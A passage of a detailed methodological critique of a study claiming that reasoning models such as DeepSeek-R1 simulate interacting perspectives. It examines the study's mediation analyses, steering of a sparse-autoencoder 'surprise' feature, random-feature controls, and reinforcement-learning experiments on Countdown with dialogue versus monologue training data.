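From this analysis, Kim and colleagues report that "more than 20% of accuracy is explained" by social behaviours, directly and indirectly. They say they calculated each path's share by dividing its coefficient by the sum of all the paths' coefficients. In the published estimates, the two social paths add up to 0.08, which is 57% of 0.14 or 31% of 0.26. Both shares are above 20%, but people would not normally describe either as "more than 20%". The published estimates are for R1 alone, while the claim covers both reasoning models, which could account for some of the difference.

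Whatever the correct number is, it's a share of the accuracy gap between types of model. On the published estimates, the social paths amount to about 8 percentage points. This doesn't mean that social behaviours produce a fifth of the correct answers, or that R1 would lose a fifth of its accuracy without them. The share also doesn't measure how well the equations fit the data, and it could exceed 100% if some paths were positive and others negative.

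The social path can be interpreted as a causal effect only if we assume that nothing outside the analysis affects both the social behaviours and accuracy. We also have to assume that nothing outside the analysis affects both the type of model and anything the model type is supposed to affect. Statistical significance doesn't show that these assumptions hold, because an unmeasured common cause can produce a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

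Objections and correct answers may both come from an ability to notice mistakes. Reinforcement learning on correct answers probably improves that ability, and a model that notices more mistakes will write more objections and give more correct answers. In the example with objections, b would still be 0.02 and the share would still be 40% even if the wording of the objections did not help the model answer correctly.

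Mediation analysis is hard to apply to a comparison between differently trained models because reinforcement learning can improve arithmetic, persistence and the choice of method along with any social behaviour. The equations also assume that a social behaviour helps every model equally. An objection in R1's trace may help more than the same objection in V3's, because R1 is better at fixing the problem afterwards.

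Problem difficulty can also distort the analysis. The comparisons of how often each behaviour occurs adjust for the individual problem, but the published equations don't, although they do adjust for length. Since R1 is more conversational on problems that models tend to get wrong, this omission would probably make social behaviour look less useful than it is. The estimated social path could therefore be either too small or too large.

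### Why cognitive behaviours seem to contribute nothing

The near-zero estimate for cognitive behaviours is surprising, given how much training on them helped Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment.

The labels may be part of the explanation. The judge's definition of verification comes from Countdown, where it means checking a result against the target number, with examples such as "Since 25 is not equal to 22". That definition doesn't suit a chemistry question, which has no target number. In R1's annotated chemistry trace, the judge's first five passages for the "critical verifier" all have a verification count of zero, although four have at least one conflict of perspectives. One of these passages points out that a compound isn't aromatic after all. Most people would call that a check, but this analysis counts it mainly as social behaviour.

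Kim and colleagues also assume that social behaviours lead to cognitive ones, so they credit any shared contribution to the social behaviours. It is just as plausible that cognitive behaviours lead to social ones, as when a model finds a mistake and then expresses it as an objection. The data can't distinguish the two orders, because the judge counted both kinds of behaviour in the same finished text.

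### Comparing one model's attempts at the same problem

A better comparison is to have one model attempt the same problem many times, so that the traces vary while the training and difficulty stay the same. Kim and colleagues do not describe repeated attempts in their main dataset, but other researchers have used this design to study checking and self-correction.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, gave 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions to ten reasoning models, including an earlier release of R1, and collected 16 traces per question from each model. They used Llama 4 Maverick to label each passage as progress, which produces something that later steps use, or review, which checks, restates or undoes earlier material. Its labels matched human ones about 90% of the time. The "review ratio" is the fraction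 of a trace's characters in review passages.

To remove the effect of question difficulty, they subtracted each question's averages from the values for its traces before calculating the correlation. Suppose a model solves a question in half of its attempts, and an average of 40% of its text is review. A correct trace with 30% review scores +0.5 for correctness and −0.10 for review, which counts towards a negative correlation. Questions that a model always or never solved drop out because they can't show how correct traces differ from incorrect ones.

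In most of the models, traces with more review were less likely to be correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception in mathematics, where its traces with more review were more likely to be correct. The correlations were most consistent on harder mathematics problems. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models occasionally benefited from more review.

Heavy reviewing could be a symptom of a trace going wrong rather than a cause. Feng and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a diagram of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The fraction of failed steps predicted wrong answers more reliably than length or review did, in all ten models and both subjects. A trace that goes wrong early will probably have more failed steps, more review and a worse answer.

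In a further test, Feng and colleagues generated 64 traces per problem and selected the one with the least review (or, for Claude, the most), which improved accuracy for most models. They regard this as causal evidence, but they selected among finished traces and did not change how much a model reviewed its work. The test therefore shows only that the correlation can be used to pick better answers.

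They also found no consistent relationship across the ten models between a model's average review ratio and its accuracy. Some models check their work heavily as a matter of style. All ten are reasoning models, so this result doesn't explain the gap between R1 and V3, but it is a reason not to draw general conclusions from two pairs of models.

### Whether second thoughts change the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked possible answers through the traces of eight reasoning models, including R1-0528, the release in the main study. They collected 3,427 traces per model on five sets of mathematics problems and had a language model find every point where a trace reached a possible answer. Human readers judged 94% of a sample of these extractions to be correct. Kang and colleagues treated all the text after the first possible answer as reflection.

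More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

The 90% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is, because reflection can't improve an answer that is already correct. If a model's first answers are right 80 times out of 100 and reflection raises this to 83, the gain is only three points, but the model has corrected a net 15% of its wrong answers. The definition also leaves out everything before the first possible answer. In R1's chemistry trace, for example, the arguments about a compound's structure come long before R1 settles on a number of hydrogen atoms.

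Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier problems, while the main study, by Kim and colleagues, found more conversation on harder ones. Different counting methods probably explain this apparent conflict. Kang and colleagues counted reflection only after the first possible answer, which appeared later in the trace on the difficult sets, so they treated any earlier questioning as ordinary reasoning. Kim and colleagues counted conversational behaviours anywhere in a trace, and their problems also covered a much wider range of subjects.

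In a training experiment relevant to the mediation analysis, Kang and colleagues took correct traces that contained at least six possible answers and cut them off at different points, so that some training sets had much more reflection than others. Each set contained 28 million tokens. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on traces cut at the first, and they also wrote longer traces. But 3.75 points of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 from later reflection.

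Training on reflective traces mostly made the models better at reaching the right answer the first time, though someone comparing only the finished models might easily credit their extra reflection. Conversational training could also improve a model's reasoning in general, even if the conversation in any particular trace contributes little to the answer.

Changes of strategy in the middle of a trace also seldom improved accuracy in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of more than a million traces from different models, stages of training and kinds of problem. These changes were rare and didn't become more common with training. However, accuracy reliably improved when the researchers deliberately triggered a change while the model was uncertain.

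These results are compatible if spontaneous changes of direction mostly happen when a model is already struggling. They also suggest that changing direction at the right moment can help, which is closer to what a society of thought would need. But prompting an uncertain model to reconsider gives it another attempt at the problem, which might help without any change of perspective.

### Reflection is not the same as a social role

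None of these three studies measured social roles. "Review" includes rereading and restating as well as disagreement, and a reflection can repeat a calculation without introducing a second point of view. A change of strategy may also involve no disagreement.

Kim and colleagues could therefore reply that the results support their theory. They warn in their introduction that reasoning can fail when a model goes along with a misleading first claim, as a group does when its members are too agreeable. A trace that keeps confirming its first answer would be an example. On their account, traces are useful when different perspectives conflict, so a measure that counts conflict and repetition together would miss the benefit.

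This reply is reasonable, but the measures overlap more than it suggests. Kim and colleagues' example of a conflict of perspectives is "Wait, that can't be right...", which Feng and colleagues would normally count as review. They also scored how clearly each review passage gave a reason for checking, such as a specific mismatch. A check with a reason is closer to an argument than a bare "let me double-check", but the clarity of the reasons had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

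A direct test would apply the social labels to repeated attempts by one model, such as Feng and colleagues' R1 traces, which include 16 attempts at each question. Researchers could count conflict and reconciliation separately from verification, then compare attempts at the same question that had similar numbers of failed steps. If attempts with more conflict still succeeded more often, the social labels would capture something that existing measures of reflection miss. If only verification predicted success, the social labels would add little.

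## Steering a conversational feature inside the model

Kim and colleagues also tested causation directly by steering a model while it wrote. Amplifying a "surprise" feature doubled the model's accuracy on Countdown, but how strongly this supports the idea of a society of thought depends on what else the amplification changed.

### How they chose the feature

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, has 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. The sparse autoencoder for its layer 15 learned its 32,768 features from SlimPajama, a general collection of text for training language models. That text is ordinary writing, including some conversation, rather than reasoning traces.

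To find conversational features, Kim and colleagues collected about 50 passages that strongly activated each feature. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite rated every passage from 0, "clearly a single-person thought", to 100, "clearly a conversation or a response to someone". A feature's "conversation ratio" is the share of its passages that counted as conversational. The researchers kept features with a ratio above 50% that also tended to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence.

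They picked feature 30939 from these candidates, which Gemini-2.5-Pro summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". The feature responds to words like "Oh!" and is active on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000. They chose it because, in research on human conversation, expressions of surprise often signal a shift between contrasting perspectives.

The feature's conversation ratio was 65.7%, which put it in the 99th percentile. Roughly 330 features had higher ratios, so the choice also depended on judgement. The ratio is based on only 50 passages, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and about a third of those passages were not conversational. A feature for surprise is a reasonable place to look for social reasoning, but it could just as well mark one person's discovery, since people also say "Oh!" when they are alone.

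### Adding the feature to every token

While the model wrote, Kim and colleagues changed its layer-15 activations according to this formula:

h′_t = h_t + s·d

Here h_t is the original activation at token t, d is the direction of feature 30939, and s is the steering strength. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the feature's direction was d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With s = 10, the new activation is (9, 9). Its component along d rises by 10, from 2.6 to 12.6, while the component at right angles to d stays the same. A negative s moves the activation in the opposite direction.

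The researchers tried seven strengths from −15 to +15 and dropped the two extremes because accuracy fell there. On 1,024 Countdown problems, the model scored 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10. The table compares both steered conditions with the unsteered one and, apart from accuracy, shows average changes in the number of instances per trace, as counted by an LLM judge.

| Change from no steering | At −10 | At +10 |
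|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy (percentage points)** | **−3.3** | **+27.7** |
| Question-answering | −0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shifts | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflicts of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| Subgoal setting | −0.17 | +0.62 |
| Backward chaining | −0.35 | +0.81 |

The figures for the four conversational behaviours are adjusted for trace length, but those for the four cognitive behaviours are unadjusted differences, so part of the large rise in verification may come from longer traces.

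The gain at +10 is more than 280 additional problems, far too many to be due to chance. Since the model and the problems were the same in both conditions, the added vector must have caused the gain. It is much less clear that the gain came from conversation. All eight behaviours rose together, and an ordinary search for a solution would meet several of the conversational definitions. One of the judge's examples of question-answering is "Let's try X...? This gives us Y", and a perspective shift can be a move to a different approach. On Countdown, a model that tries more sums will score higher on question-answering and perspective shifts, whether or not it simulates anyone else.

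The feature is usually active on one token in 6,000, but the steering also increased it on every other token, including digits and plus signs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of constant steering, which may differ from what happens when the model writes an occasional "Oh!".

### One puzzle with and without steering

In a published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short, confident solution that divided 54 by 2.5, multiplied 52 by 1.5 and subtracted 3. It had not been given 2.5, 1.5 or 3, and its final expression equals 127.6. The model still wrote, "This step-by-step approach ensures that each number is used exactly once".

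At +10, the model began "Okay, so I have this problem" and continued for much longer. It suggested dividing 77 by 2, then wrote "but I don't have a 2". It introduced new attempts with "Another idea" and "Wait, let me see". It set aside 52 − 77 because a negative number "might not help", but after a long search it returned to that step, added the resulting −25 to 46 + 54, and reached 75. It then wrote "Oh, wait, that works!" and checked that it had used each number once.

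The steered trace is clearly better, but its advantages are that the model keeps trying, pays attention to the rules and returns to a step it had rejected too early. A reader could attribute these behaviors to several characters, though one patient person would do the same things. The "Oh" also comes after the successful sum, so the surprise marks a discovery the model had already made.

The opening of the steered trace suggests another explanation for the gain in accuracy. It is typical of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, whereas the unsteered trace reads more like a brief answer from an instruction-tuned model. If the example is representative, steering may have triggered the long style of reasoning that the model learned from R1 but wasn't using on this prompt. Anything else that triggered that style might then raise accuracy too.

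The prompt limited each number to one use, but in the scoring procedure that Kim and colleagues describe, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite checked only whether the final value matched the target. They don't mention a check for repeated or invented numbers, so an answer of 77 − 2 might have counted as a correct way to make 75.

It's hard to guess which condition this would favour. In the example, the unsteered model broke the rules and the steered one checked them, so strict scoring might widen the gap. But a longer search gives a model more chances to find an illegal equation that reaches the target. A short program could settle this without a language model by evaluating every answer and comparing its numbers with those in the puzzle.

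### Comparison with random features

Steering with any feature might improve accuracy, perhaps by disrupting an unhelpful pattern in the model's reasoning. To test this, Kim and colleagues steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, trying each on 16 problems, for 4,800 attempts per group. Accuracy was 4.17 percentage points higher with the conversational features (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 6.8 points). Feature 30939 produced a much larger gain than either group.

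This shows that steering does not double accuracy for every feature. It also provides some evidence that conversational features help more than others on average. However, the conversational features had to become active near the start of a sentence, while the description of the non-conversational group includes no such requirement. Writers put words such as "so", "now" and "but" at the start of sentences to set the direction of what follows, so the difference of 4 points could come from position in the sentence. The cut-off for the conversational group was also loose, since a feature needed only an above-average conversation ratio, not the 50% required of the features considered alongside feature 30939.

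The 4.17-point figure compares two steered groups, so it doesn't by itself show whether either did better than the unsteered model. The steering strength for each feature was twice the highest activation found in sample text, which may be enough to disrupt a model's writing. If so, the conversational features might have scored higher only because they disrupted it less.

The control is also a poor test of individual features. A feature with a true accuracy of 27%, tested on 16 problems, will typically score about 11 points too high or too low, so some non-conversational features could be as helpful as feature 30939 without standing out from the noise.

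A closer comparison would use a feature chosen just as carefully but for a reason unrelated to conversation, such as feature 18556 in the same dictionary, described as "transitions and conclusions in a logical argument or explanation". If steering with that feature on all 1,024 problems also doubled accuracy, the conversational character of feature 30939 would look incidental to its effect. The social interpretation would be considerably stronger if several carefully chosen logical features had no effect on accuracy.

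### More conversation or more attempts

Kim and colleagues used mediation analysis again to examine how steering improved accuracy. This analysis has a firmer starting point than their analysis of different models because they set the steering strength themselves. They estimated an indirect effect of 0.066 through the four cognitive behaviours and a direct effect of 0.228. By these estimates, about 22% of the total effect passes through behaviours like verification.

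They take the direct effect as a sign that conversational features help the model explore possible solutions more effectively. The direct effect is whatever didn't pass through the judge's counts of the four cognitive behaviours. It could include conversation, longer traces, more careful arithmetic, better attention to the rules, or checks that the judge missed. The analysis doesn't include the conversational behaviours as mediators, so it doesn't estimate how much they contributed.

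The indirect estimate is less secure because the researchers controlled the steering but not how often the model then verified its work. A steered trace may contain more verification because the model found more candidate sums to check, and finding those candidates, rather than the verification, could have raised its accuracy.

A simple calculation shows how much could come from extra attempts alone. Suppose an unsteered trace amounts to one try with a 27.1% chance of success, and a model making several independent tries keeps any that works. After n tries, its chance of success is:

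1 − (1 − 0.271)ⁿ

With n = 2.5, this is about 54.6%, almost exactly the steered accuracy. Tries at the same puzzle aren't independent, because they tend to all fail on a hard one, so the true n would have to be higher. But the steered example contains far more than 2.5 times as much searching. Countdown especially suits this strategy because a model can recognise a correct answer immediately by checking it against the target number, which a chemistry question doesn't provide.

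Researchers could separate these explanations by making the unsteered model continue until it had tried as many distinct sums as the steered model, then comparing their accuracy. If the steered model were still more accurate, that would show that steering improved the quality of the search as well as its length.

### What happened when they suppressed the feature

If conversation is an important part of how this model solves problems, taking it away should hurt. At −10, the traces contained 1.35 fewer conflicts of perspectives on average, a bigger change than the 1.06 added at +10. Yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, or about 34 problems. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is 1.9 points, so the fall may be partly or wholly noise. (Since the problems were the same, a paired test would be more sensitive.)

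A fixed benefit per conflict cannot explain both results. If 1.06 additional conflicts produced the entire 27.7-point gain, each would add about 26 points. Removing 1.35 conflicts should then lower the score by about 35 points, which is more than the model's entire score without steering.

This could still be consistent with a society of thought. The puzzles that the model solves without steering are probably the easier ones, which may not need debate. Extra debate could then help the model solve harder puzzles, even though removing debate barely affects the easy ones. Or perhaps reconciliation is the behaviour that helps, since it rose by 0.42 and fell by only 0.05, much like accuracy. But verification also rose more than it fell, and we can't tell from results at two steering strengths which behaviour mattered.

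Negative steering also does more than ablate feature 30939, which is normally inactive on almost every token. Where the feature is inactive, there is nothing to remove, and subtracting its direction pushes the activations to values they may rarely take in ordinary writing. A cleaner test would set the feature to zero only where it is active and change nothing else. The suppression result suggests that this model can drop much of its conversational wording with little loss in performance, at least on the puzzles it already solves.

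### Steering backtracking and uncertainty without speakers

Researchers can steer a reasoning model without referring to conversation. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied behaviours such as expressing uncertainty, testing an idea with an example, backtracking and adding outside knowledge. Like Gandhi and colleagues, they defined these behaviours without mentioning a speaker.

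Venhoff and colleagues used three small models distilled from R1, including the Llama model that Kim and colleagues later steered. The models wrote traces for 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem-solving, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in them. They calculated steering vectors in much the same way as the persona vectors, by subtracting the overall average activation from the average during each behaviour.

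The researchers included the token just before each labelled passage, where the model is about to switch into the behaviour. They then estimated how strongly the vector at each layer affected the model's next word. Based on these estimates, they chose layer 12 for the Llama model, close to layer 15, which the Countdown experiment used. They avoided early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words.

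On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made it less common. The vectors for most behaviours also pointed in distinct directions. This is good evidence that researchers can control behaviours such as backtracking without first finding a social feature. But Venhoff and colleagues measured changes in the text, not the accuracy of the answers, so we can't compare their results with the doubling on Countdown.

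We also can't assume that the two studies steered different things. Adding the backtracking vector might produce more "Wait" and "Another idea", which a judge given social definitions would label as conflict and perspective shift. Feature 30939 might also overlap with the backtracking vector. The text fits both the backtracking and the social descriptions, and we can't settle which is right by looking at the vectors, because they are unlabeled.

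Since both studies used the same model, researchers should be able to compare the backtracking vector and feature 30939 directly. They could recalculate the backtracking vector at layer 15 and measure its angle with feature 30939. They could then steer the model on the same 1,024 puzzles, first with the backtracking vector and then with the part of feature 30939 orthogonal to it. If the backtracking vector produced the whole gain and the orthogonal part produced none, the experiment would give no reason to explain the gain by social roles. The opposite result would mean that the conversational feature contributes something that backtracking doesn't.

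### Whether these features detect reasoning or just words

Researchers often find features that seem to represent reasoning by looking for those that are more active in reasoning traces than in other text. But reasoning traces also contain more of certain words, such as "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that many of these features may simply respond to such words.

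Their argument starts with how a sparse autoencoder saves effort. They imagine an activation with two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part, of strength a, is a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait". The second part, g, represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning and is spread across many directions. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce h, with a penalty of λ times the total strength of the features it uses. In the simplest case, where all the directions are at right angles, the best solution shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

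Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the varied part has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.6, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but a component of the varied part is kept only if it exceeds 0.3, three times its typical size. The bound that Ma and colleagues prove implies that less than 0.3% of the varied part's squared length remains, so the autoencoder keeps the word but loses nearly all of the reasoning that went with it.

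They present this as a simplified model, not a full account of training. The exact bound doesn't apply to the autoencoder for feature 30939, because it uses a different rule, JumpReLU, which cuts off small values without shrinking large ones. But it seems likely to favor strong and consistent cues in a similar way.

To test the idea, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. One of the models was the same distilled Llama model, though they tested it at layer 19 and with a different autoencoder. There, 77 of 100 features selected on mathematics traces became more active, as did 59 of 100 selected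 on more general questions.

For each feature that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a hypothesis about the pattern the feature detects. It then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

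This is a strict standard because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature could fail even if it usually tracks reasoning well. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would be likely to pass. Their results are a reason to distrust labels on individual features, but they don't show that these models lack internal representations of reasoning.

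Kim and colleagues already describe feature 30939 as a discourse marker and don't claim that it represents reasoning, so showing that it responds to "Oh!" would only confirm their description. The objection also doesn't undermine the doubling of accuracy on Countdown, because amplifying a pure word detector could still improve accuracy. Everything a language model writes becomes part of its input, so a push towards exclamations and second thoughts can change the calculations that follow.

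The objection weakens the inference from "Oh!" to several interacting perspectives. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature that detects "wait" could make a model write that word more often and change its style, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection or backtracking. By the same reasoning, steering a feature that detects "Oh!" could make a trace sound like a conversation even if the feature doesn't represent a second participant.

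They also steered three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct in a small experiment. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, and no feature improved the model's score on competition mathematics. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, although the first two falls are large. They set the steering strength to twice each feature's maximum activation, as Kim and colleagues did for their random features. Gemma is a different model, but these falls make it more plausible that the 4-point difference between the random groups partly reflects unequal damage from steering.

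The automatic descriptions of features may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues list features that became more active under steering, and feature 26139 appears in two of the lists with identical activity figures. One list describes it as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and the other as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". Since the model was solving arithmetic puzzles, the mathematical description is easier to believe, but a researcher who saw only the social description would have counted the feature as evidence of social behaviour.

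Feature 30939 has a more convincing label because its example passages contain conversational exclamations. Still, researchers could easily adapt Ma and colleagues' tests to it by inserting "Oh!" into a monologue about someone searching for their keys and rewriting a heated argument without exclamations. If the feature activated on the monologue but not on the argument, it would be tracking a word. The opposite result would be much better evidence that steering the feature makes the model represent an exchange between people.

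## Training models on dialogue and on monologue

Steering changes a model only while researchers are adding the vector. Training changes what the model has learned, so researchers can use it to test whether a model starts using conversation without being asked, and whether learning from conversations makes it better at solving problems. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on each question, using small base models and Countdown.

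### Rewarding only the answer

They gave Qwen-2.5-3B, the stronger of the two base models that Gandhi and colleagues had studied, 250 steps of reinforcement learning. At each step the model made four attempts at each of 128 puzzles, writing up to 1,024 tokens per attempt, and earned this reward:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and a single equation inside the proper tags. A wrong answer in the right format therefore earns 0.1 and a correct answer in that format earns 1, regardless of how the reasoning is written.

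Every ten steps, Kim and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 other puzzles and had an LLM judge count the behaviours in its traces. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-answering increased first, followed by perspective shifts and conflicts of perspectives, which rose together. Shifts began to decline after about step 160, while the other two kept rising. Reconciliation barely rose. Among the cognitive behaviours, verification grew the most and backtracking also grew, while subgoal setting and backward chaining rose slightly and then declined.

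The model became more conversational without any reward for it and without R1's earlier training on a conversational style. But Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen already verified and backtracked before reinforcement learning, so the training may have amplified existing behaviors.

Rewarding correct answers can also make a behaviour more common when it doesn't contribute to success. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempts. In half of them, it gives up after one sum and is right 10% of the time. In the other half, it keeps trying and is right 40% of the time. It writes "no luck, let's try again" in 20% of the brief attempts and 80% of the persistent ones, but the phrase has no effect. The phrase appears in half of all attempts but in 170 of the 250 correct ones, or 68%. Rewarding correct answers makes persistence more common, so the phrase becomes more common too.

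The trace that Kim and colleagues published to illustrate the change looks a lot like this. After 120 steps of training, the model had to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It tried eight sums, noting each time that the result wasn't 14, and in between made remarks such as "It seems like we need to rethink our approach." The judge split these sums and remarks between two personas, a calculator and an evaluator.

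In total, the judge counted eight instances of question-answering, eight conflicts of perspectives and eight verifications, or one of each for every failed sum. All eight conflicts are in the calculator's passages rather than the evaluator's. So in this trace, a "conflict of perspectives" is a sum that misses the target, and it occurs within a single persona. If the judge labelled other Countdown traces the same way, all three counts would rise whenever the model tried more sums. Kim and colleagues observe that verification rose "in lockstep" with question-answering, as one would expect if the judge applied both labels to the same lines.

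The trace also ends in failure, with the model concluding that the puzzle "might be impossible", although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 solves it. The model never tried multiplication or division, and its eight attempts covered only four combinations because several repeated an earlier sum in a different order. A second perspective could usefully have suggested another operation here, but the evaluator only commented on the lack of progress.

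At step 40, the model had to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28. It listed expressions containing numbers that weren't in the puzzle and settled on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38. By step 120, it was using the right numbers and checking its totals. A reader could fully describe these gains in rule-following and verification without mentioning a second speaker.

Kim and colleagues suggest that perspective shifts declined because the model could reach an answer with fewer of them. That is plausible, but it suggests that a model relies on shifting while it is still learning. The decline also resembles a change in the Qwen model in Gandhi and colleagues' study, which stopped commenting on its checks as it got better.

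Countdown gives a model little to reconcile, since a sum either reaches the target or doesn't. The steering results had left open the possibility that reconciliation was the behaviour that helped, but here accuracy rose to 58% with almost no reconciliation.

### Teaching a format before the reward

The second experiment added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. One group of models learned to reproduce sample solutions written as dialogues, another learned from samples written as monologues, and a third skipped this stage.

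Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model, wrote 3,600 dialogues, with equal numbers for two, three and four speakers. Kim and colleagues selected 600 that reached the correct answer, 500 for training and 100 for validation, and had the same model write correct monologues for the same 600 problems. The small models trained on their 500 samples five times, for about 40 updates, before starting reinforcement learning.

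In one pair of samples, the puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The dialogue first introduces an "extrovert mathematician" and an "analytical engineer". The mathematician subtracts 25 from 30 to get 5, and the engineer proposes multiplying by 4. The mathematician likes the idea but points out that this gives 20, not 32. "Wait, let me recalculate," the engineer replies, and the sample ends with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 as the group's consensus. In the monologue, a single voice gets 5, adds 3, multiplies by 4 and checks the result.

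The models that had learned from dialogues improved faster:

| Model and training step | After monologues | After dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 18% | 40% |

Judging by the published curves, Qwen without any fine-tuning had reached only about 6% by step 40, so fine-tuning on either format gave the model a large head start.

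Kim and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the two formats end at the same accuracy. In the text, they write that models trained on dialogues "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", but in the caption to the curves, they write that both formats "eventually converge". Qwen's curves support the caption, since its two fine-tuned versions finish with almost the same accuracy and the version without fine-tuning eventually catches up. Llama's two versions stay far apart, which supports the text.

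For Qwen, dialogues sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. The dialogue version led by ten points at step 40, but it had been gaining nearly a point per step, so the monologue version may have been only about ten steps behind. The Llama result is more impressive because the dialogue version scored more than twice as high after 150 steps and stayed ahead. It had probably learned something that the monologue version hadn't.

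The random choice of test puzzles can't explain these gaps, since the standard error of the ten-point difference is only about two points. Variation between training runs might, because reinforcement learning on a small model can go well or badly depending on what the model tries early on. In a side comparison of two training algorithms, Kim and colleagues report that Qwen without fine-tuning finished 250 steps with a reward of 0.5665. If all its answers were in the right format, its accuracy was (0.5665 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 52%, lower than the 58% in the main experiment. Either this was a separate run that went less well, or many of the answers broke the format. Repeating each condition several times would show how much of Llama's 22-point gap comes from the training samples.

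### What else differs between the formats

Kim and colleagues argue that "conversational structure itself" must be responsible for the improvement, because the problems and answers were identical in both conditions. The identical problems do rule out the possibility that one group of models trained on easier or more useful puzzles. But the solutions differ in several ways besides the number of speakers.

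| | Dialogue | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the larger model | Simulate a group of thinkers with distinct personas, and note that disagreement can help | Reason step by step |
| Start of the sample | A description of each speaker | The solution |
| Countdown sample | One failed attempt and a recalculation | No failed attempt, one check at the end |
| Common-divisor sample | A mistake, an objection and a correction | No mistake |
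| Ball-swapping sample | About 175 words, plus about 95 describing the speakers | About 75 words |

The first row matters most. When Kim and colleagues asked the larger model for dialogues, they told it not to be "overly positive or polite" and mentioned that disagreements can be useful. They asked for nothing similar in the monologues, such as doubts, second attempts or corrections. The dialogues and monologues therefore differed both in the number of speakers and in whether the prompt encouraged disagreement or doubt.

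The common-divisor sample shows what such a request can produce. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, the first speaker wrongly rejects 2 and 7 as the multipliers of 8, saying they share a factor. The second speaker objects, the first admits the oversight, and they arrive at 72. The monologue accepts the pair immediately and gets the same answer. Only the dialogue therefore gives a small model trained on it an example of how to recover from a mistake.

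However, the other two published samples contain no mistakes or disagreements. In one, two speakers work out how many ways five fashion models can wear three outfits. In the other, three speakers take turns tracking five coloured balls as players swap them. One speaker offers to make a diagram and another praises the idea, but no diagram appears. If most of the 500 dialogues resemble these two, extra corrections can't account for much of the gain. Length would then be a more likely alternative to the social explanation, because a model that learns to write more has more room to try another calculation. Counting failed attempts and corrections in both training sets would help test this, and the researchers could do it with the judge they were already using.

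Kim and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data as solutions to Countdown puzzles, but none of the three sample pairs in their supplement is a Countdown puzzle. It is unclear whether they trained on a mixture of problems or printed samples from a different set.

They describe a step for matching length only for Llama, where they merged the text of all the speakers into a single reasoning block "to ensure comparable sequence lengths". Merging removes the tags around each speaker's turns but leaves the words, so the dialogues were probably still longer than the monologues. It also makes the samples look more like ordinary reasoning traces, which don't mark changes of speaker. Llama had the larger gain without the tags, so explicit speaker labels probably weren't essential to that gain.

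During reinforcement learning, the models could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a model that began by describing its speakers had fewer tokens left for arithmetic. The dialogue-trained Qwen learned faster, and if it kept writing these descriptions, it did so despite this disadvantage.

Defenders of the social account could reply that failed attempts and corrections are part of conversation. On their theory, a model comes to verify and backtrack through disagreement between perspectives, so dialogues would naturally contain more failed attempts and corrections. This is a fair defence of dialogues as training data, since a developer who wants a model to correct itself may find simulated arguments a convenient source of corrections. But if every correction counts as conversation, then so does a solitary thinker fixing a mistake, and the theory predicts nothing beyond what an account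 based on checking already predicts. To test whether the speakers themselves matter, researchers would need monologues with the same attempts, mistakes and corrections as the dialogues.

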